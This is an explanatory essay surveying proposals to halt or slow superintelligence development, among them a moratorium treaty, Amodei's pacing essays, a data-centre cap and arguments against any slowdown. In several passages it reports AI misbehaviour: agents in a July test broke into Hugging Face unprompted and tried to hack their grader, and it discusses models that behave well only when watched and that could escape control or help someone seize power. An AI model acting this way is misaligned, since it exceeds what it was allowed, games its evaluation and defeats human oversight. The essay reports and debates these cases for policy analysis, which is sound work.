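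The paper says that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but that limits on computation would fail without such restrictions. By one estimate it cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After a little more than four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²², and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week without telling the authorities. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

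A ban of this kind has some precedent in American nuclear law. Since 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons has been secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. The courts have not decided whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question. An AI ban would affect far more ordinary commercial and university work. Enforcement would depend on people as much as equipment. Researchers would give interviews under Article IX, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations.

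### From suspicion to force

Governments would share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and request short-notice inspections of suspected sites under Article X. The whole Council must agree to each inspection, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The formal procedure would be weakest against the two countries whose compliance matters most, though each could still monitor the other with spies and satellites.

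Under Article XI, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the government give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Article XII also allows "protective actions". Except in an emergency, governments would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the action to take territory or change a regime. Other parties would agree not to retaliate.

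The proposal calls for putting these threats in writing, on the grounds that a clear threat should deter better than a vague one. It cites precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, powerful countries attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. These cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the violator were China or the United States. Also, a country outside the treaty would not have promised to hold back its own response.

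A government could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice under Article XV, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it then began building superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. That treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel also built nuclear weapons. By the authors' own standard, even one comparable failure would mean that an AI treaty had failed.

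### How it would begin and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch six stages, which they present as one possible path rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on important AI systems, and warn each other about large training runs.
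3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries begin to make commitments.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Governments put money and people into alignment and into problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely.

A gradual start fits the history of arms control but conflicts with the authors' warning against delay. Companies could train more dangerous systems during the first three stages, and the treaty would then have to control those as well.

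The treaty has no end date. Under the proposal, governments might end the halt once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Leaders could add conditions about jobs or the distribution of power.

None of these conditions is in the articles themselves. Article XIII lets the technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits still work, and Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years. But only the Council can amend the treaty, by consensus. In practice, the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to end it, whatever the scientists concluded. If one country refused, the halt would continue unless the other withdrew from the treaty.

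### What the authors concede

The authors accept that the treaty would deprive people of useful AI, impose costs on companies and financial markets, and require the United States to give up its lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to long moratoria partly because of what people would lose while waiting. Foreign inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets.

Governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. Proponents of a moratorium reply that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. Limiting inspectors' powers might reduce the danger of abuse, but a government that wanted to abuse those powers would also be enforcing the limits.

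They also acknowledge ways the treaty could fail. Governments currently lack the political will for it. Because chips would still exist, a country that broke the treaty might advance before others could stop it. A new kind of AI that needed little computation could make the treaty ineffective. If leaders believed someone was secretly building superintelligence, they might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

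### Other proposals for a halt

*A Narrow Path*, by the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. If countries implement them correctly, these measures "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". Counted from the mid-2020s, when ControlAI wrote the plan, that period ends in the mid-2040s, about five years after Plan A's date. The 20 years is how long ControlAI expects the measures to work, not a date for resuming development. In a later phase, international institutions would keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development.

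ControlAI puts more effort than the treaty's drafters into creating the missing political will. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the group's campaign to inform the public and work directly with politicians, for which it has already drafted bills for Britain and the United States. A draft bill gives a sympathetic legislator something to introduce, but a national law cannot secure China's participation, which a worldwide halt depends on.

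In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, bases his proposed limit on the type of system. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that this combination allows AI to replace people outright, and that AI without it could still advance medicine, science and education as a tool under human control.

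He would place hard limits on the computation used to train AI and to run it, which would restrict how powerful a system is and how fast it works. Security features in the chips would help enforce the limits. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability. The liability rule matters because a developer can use ordinary software to make a trained model more autonomous, which a limit on training alone would not prevent. Countries could begin with their own rules and add international agreements later.

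Aguirre also gives reasons for a halt that would apply even if alignment were solved. Obedient superhuman systems could still concentrate power in a few companies, replace most intellectual workers, or frighten a rival into starting a war. He allows that people might eventually build more independent systems, but only once they have the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to. He does not explain in his summary how humanity would make that decision.

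The much shorter Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers, public figures and members of the public. The idea therefore appeals well beyond one institute, though the signatories would not necessarily accept a ban on algorithms research or air strikes on data centres.

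| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Progress beyond top-expert level, from 2035 | The 2040 target, or later if alignment is unsolved |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Agreement between the United States and China |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, for about 20 years | Not a fixed date |
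| Aguirre | AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at top human level | Scientific understanding, capable institutions and a decision by humanity |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support |

### The disagreement with Plan A

Supporters of the treaty and of Plan A agree on much, including the need for inspections, a central role for China and the danger of a race. They differ most on how capable AI should be during the delay. Under Plan A the world would have systems at the level of top experts, while the treaty would keep general AI near its level when the treaty took effect.

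Plan A also lets computing power keep growing, whereas the treaty's Council could hold chip production close to the replacement rate and would restrict work on better chips.

Under both plans, the United States and China would have the main say in whether to resume. The plans differ more in what happens if the two countries cannot agree. Plan A sets a target date, while under the treaty the ban continues until those who want to resume persuade everyone else.

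Plan A predicts that such a halt would collapse into another race before anyone finds a safe way to end it. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a supporter of a shutdown calls a handover to AI in barely more than a decade abhorrent and argues that recent political momentum favours a complete halt. Another participant replies that no deal against all AI progress can last for millennia, and that a stronger China would make a later race harder than the present one.

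This is a serious objection, but it applies to Plan A too. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Kokotajlo and his coauthors see roughly a 48% chance of Plan A's agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo also warns that the race after such a collapse could be faster than the one before it. If a moratorium treaty had worked until it collapsed, countries would restart from older models and with much less computing power.

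Scher and colleagues also considered having governments scrap existing AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They were not convinced that the extra time was worth losing the use of present AI.

The treaty includes a way to end the moratorium, since its fifth stage is devoted to alignment and related problems. But researchers would have to do this work without expert-level AI. If alignment requires such systems, a long halt could use up the available political support without solving it. If weaker models are enough for real progress, people would be safer stopping before top-expert level and better able to survive a failure of the agreement.

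## The case for a short slowdown near the critical point

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers should slow down without stopping, and for much less than a decade. He thinks they should slow down when AI begins to automate its own development, which he believes has now started. He believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

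### Why now and not in 2023

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers worried about those dangers had little to examine. He compares such research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is that progress, he writes, has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. The second was a test in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take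 over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Failures like this give researchers real cases to work on. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, longer testing and "operational excellence". An extra year may also be more useful now than in 2023. If a race leaves only about a year between the automated coder and AI capable of taking over, as Lifland estimates, one or two extra years would double or triple the time people have with the systems most like the dangerous ones.

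This reasoning depends on lessons from present models carrying over to much stronger ones. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that present models misbehave in relevant ways. But a method that prevents such attacks today might fail on a model that can recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

Amodei expects progress to seem fast even with a slowdown, and he argues that companies can slow down together without giving up their commercial positions. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a slowdown of a year or two would delay the cures but not prevent them. He knows that the delay would still matter to people who are ill now, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

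### Three steps

Amodei first wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Staff from an organisation such as METR would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei reports in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company has since begun working with such evaluators.

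Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some useful kinds of cooperation raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does. The steps need not happen strictly in this order.

These measures would be politically easier than Plan A, at least at the start. Evaluators would see a company's secrets without publishing them, and no country would have to admit foreign inspectors before work began.

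If the United States alone slowed down by a year or two, it could lose its entire lead over China. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei would therefore slow China too, by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by stopping its companies from stealing American models or training on their outputs without permission. A short slowdown avoids the need for a treaty only if these measures delay China by a similar amount.

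### A legal speed limit

In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But he asks for a US law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models that present an unacceptable risk.

The main new idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The delay would slow the feedback loop and give people time to examine each model before it is used to build the next one. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has put off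 training its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates how much time these measures would gain. He generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. His median estimate is that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, or slightly more, because its other research continues.

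These figures come from the AI Futures Project's own model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period alone would fall well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. In August, the group proposed a wait of at least nine months as one option.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a different proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The resulting slowdown could be short or very long, depending on how fast safety research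 went.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposals do not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposals rely on agreement between companies, while Amodei would put the rules into law.

### The employees' letter

In July, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter from employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technology and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that industry and governments may need the option to gain time, and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

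An early version of the letter listed 1,171 names, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In a cautious statement quoted in The Business Times article *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said a slower pace might be needed "at some point in the future".

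Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want governments to prepare ways of coordinating, but do not ask anyone to change pace now. People could therefore sign without thinking a slowdown was necessary yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more mildly that the letter helps establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. The number of signatures is strong evidence that many insiders worry about automated research, but it does little to support a delay of any particular length.

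### Who agreed

After Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

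OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expressed a similar worry a few days earlier, writing in a post that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes the post.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's objection is understandable, since Amodei would combine global coordination with tighter controls on the chips China can buy.

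Agreement among executives has not necessarily slowed their companies. In November, ABC News reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). That pace would not break Anthropic's September commitment to admit evaluators, which does not limit how fast the company works.

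### A limit on new data centres

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes a much cruder approach, in which the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres they build. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Wenger argues that recursive self-improvement depends on massive additions of computing capacity, so even a coarse limit would bring "a significant delay". He does not estimate the length of the delay or set an end date.

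This approach is attractive because inspectors would not have to judge what each data centre was computing. Wenger models the checks on nuclear inspection. Governments would declare their largest data centres, account for chips and memory, and accept visits at short notice. He expects this to be easier than nuclear inspection, because data centres of a gigawatt or more are visible from space and advanced chips pass through only a few suppliers.

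He also thinks the industry would gain. Businesses are years away from making full use of present models, so developers could spend less on construction while revenue catches up. He concedes that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but he prefers a managed fall now to a larger one after companies have borrowed more. Other countries could join the agreement and build enough capacity to serve their own populations.

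Wenger's limit would leave existing data centres running, and their owners could move capacity from customers to research. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so a fixed number of gigawatts would provide more compute every year. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much AI research needs new sites, rather than better chips and algorithms at old ones. If research needs new sites less than Wenger assumes, the limit could achieve little even if it were easy to verify.

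### Too short, too late or too long

Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI to help them. He believes making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.

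Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Lifland's earlier estimates support a short slowdown more than his criticism suggests. He thought slowing American companies through regulation would raise the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by more than two-fifths as much as Plan A would, while adding about a tenth as much time. These are one person's judgements, and the plans differ in more than length, but the estimates are consistent with the claim that the first months of delay help the most.

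A short slowdown also has to start at the right time. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, running from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its successor without human involvement. No single event marks the critical point, so a government that waits for an unmistakable sign may act too late. If the most dangerous stretch lasts about a year, a law that takes a year to pass would miss it. Having tools ready in advance, as the employees request, would shorten the response time, though someone would still have to decide when to use them.

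Opponents of a slowdown can argue that a short pause tends to become a long one. Grace describes an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted about three decades. Under Amodei's proposals, a government agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period, and Anthropic will extend its own training delay if it is not satisfied by January. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check.

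Some pauses do end, as when geneticists in the 1970s agreed on safety rules and resumed most of their recombinant DNA experiments. Extending the slowdown could also be the right decision, since restarting on schedule with an unsafe model would defeat its purpose. But if safety determines when the slowdown ends, Amodei cannot promise that it will last only a year or two, and anyone who supports it because a short delay sacrifices little has to allow for a much longer one.

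## The case against any deliberate slowdown

Opponents of any deliberate slowdown disagree with one another almost as much as with supporters of a delay. Some expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and see no emergency that would justify special controls. Others think AI will be so powerful that the United States must reach each new level before China. Still others regard technical progress as the main source of human welfare and distrust any plan to hold it back. These premises conflict. For example, if businesses and armies need decades to absorb AI, a lead of a few months in developing it cannot matter much.

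### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI's large effects to take decades because inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limits. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent, and they argue that drastic measures to contain it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They present this as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

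Narayanan updated the argument in a conference keynote on 9 July 2026, the day Plan A appeared. He published the text as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor. He recalls that when electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric machinery but did not get the large savings they expected. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around the assembly line, which also required new training, new ways of hiring and new labour laws. Narayanan thinks the same stage of adaptation has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

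His research group has also studied why companies find AI agents hard to use. An agent with 70% accuracy may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company can leave the consistent agent to work alone, but the tests the group examined did not distinguish between the two. The group compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Its measure of reliability covered consistency, tolerance of small changes, recognition of mistakes and the harm done by failures. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

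This is good evidence about jobs but weaker evidence about danger, because a criminal can misuse AI without first reorganising a factory. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts the slow effect on employment but thinks the risks are different. AI systems develop abilities that their developers did not foresee, and he believes this may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can sell.

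Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, both Plan A and the moratorium treaty are extraordinary, even if legislatures approve them in the ordinary way.

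Kapoor and Narayanan especially oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may build or obtain capable AI. They see no bottleneck for AI comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To stop capabilities from spreading, governments would have to license new models and restrict downloads and online access. They might eventually have to control where researchers could travel. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them instead of preparing other defences.

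They would spend the effort on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When self-spreading malware appeared on the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and tested it automatically, and governments did not ration computers. Security researchers also gave away programs that find flaws far faster than people can, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to shut down large websites, and that the US government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate.

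Advocates of delay would dispute the claim about bottlenecks, since their proposals treat advanced chips as a bottleneck for AI, much as uranium is for nuclear weapons. Better algorithms make chip controls less effective over time, so the disagreement is about how long the controls would work. The two sides also have different dangers in mind. Well-maintained software makes a hospital safer from criminals and from a rogue AI of roughly human ability, but nobody knows how to make a society resilient to a superintelligence.

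Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have answered Plan A at length, and their list of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026, includes no reply to it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted an earlier passage in which they doubt that policymakers can find a compromise between two kinds of defence. They argue that defending against superintelligence requires central control over AI, while defending against terrorists and monopolies requires spreading AI widely, and that each policy makes the other danger worse. Plan A tries to do both by capping capability while opening research to everyone. It may come closer to a compromise than they thought possible, though the cap would still need a powerful enforcer.

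Narayanan accepts that his framework holds only "unless and until" something breaks the historical pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He does not think self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence. A company could claim self-improvement when a model had only tested thousands of small changes to its successor and kept the ones that worked, which older software already does. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas feed into AI would be a much larger achievement. AI is better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, so Narayanan expects early self-improvement to improve models' speed and cost more than their creativity. Some obstacles also lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment often needs clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

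If AI did take over most of its own development, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to concede that the limit they see on the speed of invention no longer held. They could still expect products and adoption to lag. The best answer from advocates of delay is that the worst dangers do not depend on adoption. An AI could escape from the company that trained it, or help that company's chief executive to seize power, before hospitals and factories had adapted. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The evidence fits their view for now, but agents' abilities are changing and it could go out of date quickly.

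The case for a slowdown depends partly on how fast AI would otherwise advance, and some people would rather plan for both possibilities than settle that disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to Plan A, writes on thezvi that adopting it would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence was never coming before 2050. He quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who is unsure whether it will come by then. Buterin suggests that both sides agree now on events that would make them much more open to a slowdown, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Sceptics would accept because they expect none of these events, and worried people would accept because they expect several.

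A self-described sceptic on Astral Codex Ten said he would support some form of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or if a model developed a biological weapon in a laboratory. He would also change his mind if an AI agent broke out of its restrictions and secretly copied itself to other systems. OpenAI's agents met part of that last condition in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

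Mowshowitz objects that people have already passed many supposed red lines without stopping, and that nobody could guarantee they would stop at the next ones. The economic triggers might also come too late. In *AI 2040*'s story without an agreement, only a few months separate top-expert-level AI from superintelligence, and unemployment statistics might not show anything unusual in time. Triggers based on what AI does inside the laboratories would give earlier warning, but sceptics are less likely to accept them because they doubt that laboratory results are a good guide to the world outside.

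### The lead over China

People who stress the national lead in AI usually expect the technology to matter a great deal. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, describes a contest for global dominance in AI. It recommends removing rules that hold companies back and speeding up permits for data centres, though it also supports research on controlling AI systems. President Trump has kept to this policy, and in September 2026 he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

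Opponents of a slowdown argue that the most capable AI will bring military and economic power, and that China's government will keep developing it whatever the United States does. If American companies slow down, China gains, and a government that represses its own people may set the terms for everyone else. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whose criticism of Plan A thezvi reproduces, objects to people who worry more about runaway AI than about China's oppression of millions today. For someone with his priorities, protection against a speculative danger could not easily justify a plan that gives up much of the American lead.

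Plan A tries to avoid this choice by slowing both countries together, but some critics think no such deal is possible. Two commenters in the same post argue that China might accept equality with the United States but would never sign an agreement that made American superiority permanent, while American leaders would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, China would find it hard to accept the larger American share of compute and robots under Plan A. Mowshowitz grants that there may be no terms both governments would accept, but he points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed, and that both countries would have more to gain from a deal once AI became more capable.

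A lead may also be worth less than its defenders suppose. *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article in Mint, points out that companies already take turns in the lead. The first to build a self-improving model might gain only a month or two before others copied its methods or found better ones. The article calls it doubtful that any winner could dominate for good without disabling its competitors. If that is right, racing achieves less unless the winner is prepared to sabotage the losers, and slowing down therefore gives up less.

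The argument for racing gets stronger as AI research becomes automated, because a company with a small lead might then pull away quickly. But the leader benefits only if it can control what it builds, and faster progress leaves less time to find out whether it can. Faster progress also gives a frightened rival more reason to attack before the leader pulls away. Advocates of a verified delay agree that one country slowing down alone could be dangerous, so they want inspectors in both countries. This is a good answer only if the inspections work. An American president who doubted that inspectors could find a large secret project would have a serious reason to keep racing, even if he shared every fear about AI.

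### Progress and the record of precaution

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defended technical progress in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He regards technology as the source of growth and thinks a slower AI industry would lead to more deaths. His main example of misguided caution is nuclear power. Many countries that feared reactor accidents kept burning coal, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. Grace's example of the ban on strep A vaccine trials also supports his side, because it shows that restraint can do harm.

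Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, applied this outlook to Plan A in comments shared by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and quoted in full by thezvi. Tabarrok asks what researchers could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model released three years later, safer. He thinks alignment has improved along with capability and will keep improving because customers want products they can control. He would not give up property rights or hand large powers to new institutions until someone clearly understands both the dangers and the solutions.

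Larsen replied that Tabarrok had misread Plan A, which would pause AI development only once systems reach the level of top human experts. Tabarrok answered that the plan's first recommendation was still to buy time. Each has a point. Plan A does call for a delay without anyone knowing exactly how researchers will use the time, but the comparison with 2023 is a stronger argument against an early pause than a late one, as Amodei's change of mind suggests.

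The claim about customers is stronger for everyday faults than for disasters. A company loses business if its agent deletes a client's database, so it has good reason to prevent that, but it would bear only a tiny share of the loss if its AI killed millions of people. Buyers would also struggle to tell a trustworthy model from one that behaved well only when watched. In an earlier post, Tabarrok suggested that if nobody will pay for something, it probably isn't very important. Mowshowitz replies that this rule fails wherever someone can explain why the market does not pay, and here the explanation is that most of the harm would fall on other people.

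Cowen's forecast is more modest than Andreessen's. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a keynote in which he argued that human bottlenecks would limit AI's effect to raising annual growth from about 2% to 2.5%. He still called AI America's "plan A" for avoiding a public debt crisis, and he did not expect mass unemployment. The extra half-point of growth would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years. That is a lot of money for a government in debt, but most of the gain might come from systems that the Plan A proposal would permit.

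Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and that people had to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. The columnist who interviewed him thought existing models could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped immediately, provided companies kept building data centres. If so, a ceiling on superintelligence would delay only the benefits that need superintelligence. Those benefits may be enormous, as Andreessen hopes, but safety researchers most fear a technology powerful enough to provide them. Someone who expects only Cowen's half a point has less reason to worry about the danger and would lose less from a delay.

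Restrictions could do harm that nobody would notice. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that a halt ten years ago would have deprived the world of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has greatly helped medical research. Another reader answers that AlphaFold does only one job, and that fear of superintelligence is no reason to stop such systems. The first replies that AlphaFold relies on neural networks, the same basic technique as general models. This is a fair objection to the moratorium treaty, which would allow AI for specific purposes but restrict research into better ways of training general models. It is a weaker objection to Plan A, under which research continues in public.

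If AI began to direct its own development, people who trust the record of progress would have to concede that the record comes from technologies that humans improved, usually slowly enough to notice mistakes. They could still argue that faster research would bring cures sooner, so each year of delay would do more harm. Mowshowitz accepts that leaving technology mostly alone has worked very well in the past, although even that took considerable deliberate steering. But he and other advocates of delay deny that we can infer much from this success about systems that could outcompete the people meant to correct them. Engineers studied the accident at Three Mile Island and made reactors safer, but nobody would be able to study a permanent loss of control and make AI safer afterward.

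### Who would control the controls

Being able to stop AI development everywhere would require tracking where the chips are and what people do with them. Naam thinks the rules in Plan A violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. In the exchange on thezvi, he agrees that Plan A aims to prevent authoritarian rule, but he calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and compares them to well-meant projects of the twentieth century. He would accept outside audits of AI companies and wants power to stay divided among companies, individuals and governments.

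One reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined a slowdown being enforced by American immigration officers with a larger budget and new orders to hunt for illegal data centres, training alongside Chinese police who drag suspects off to secret prisons. Another replied that inspectors could shut down a building and send everyone home, which would be much less cruel than detaining people. The first answered that the danger came from the agency's budget and broad mandate, which might let it go after whoever it liked. Another comment suggested that the officials who set the limit on capability could quietly abuse their power by keeping AI scarce so that they or their friends could profit.

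The danger grows with the number of people the rules cover. Plan A mainly covers large data centres, and most people would never meet an inspector. The moratorium treaty also covers much smaller clusters and some researchers, and the authorities may have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improve. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this escalation in any attempt to contain AI, and they fear that government power over what citizens can build and publish would grow permanently. They recall that in the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, but the surveillance that expanded after a wave of dynamite attacks lasted longer.

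Scher and colleagues concede that the inspectors' powers could be abused but think a superintelligence controlled by a few people at a private company would be worse. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is near. But it does not make the inspectors less dangerous, and it does little to reassure someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology and so would worry only about the new powers.

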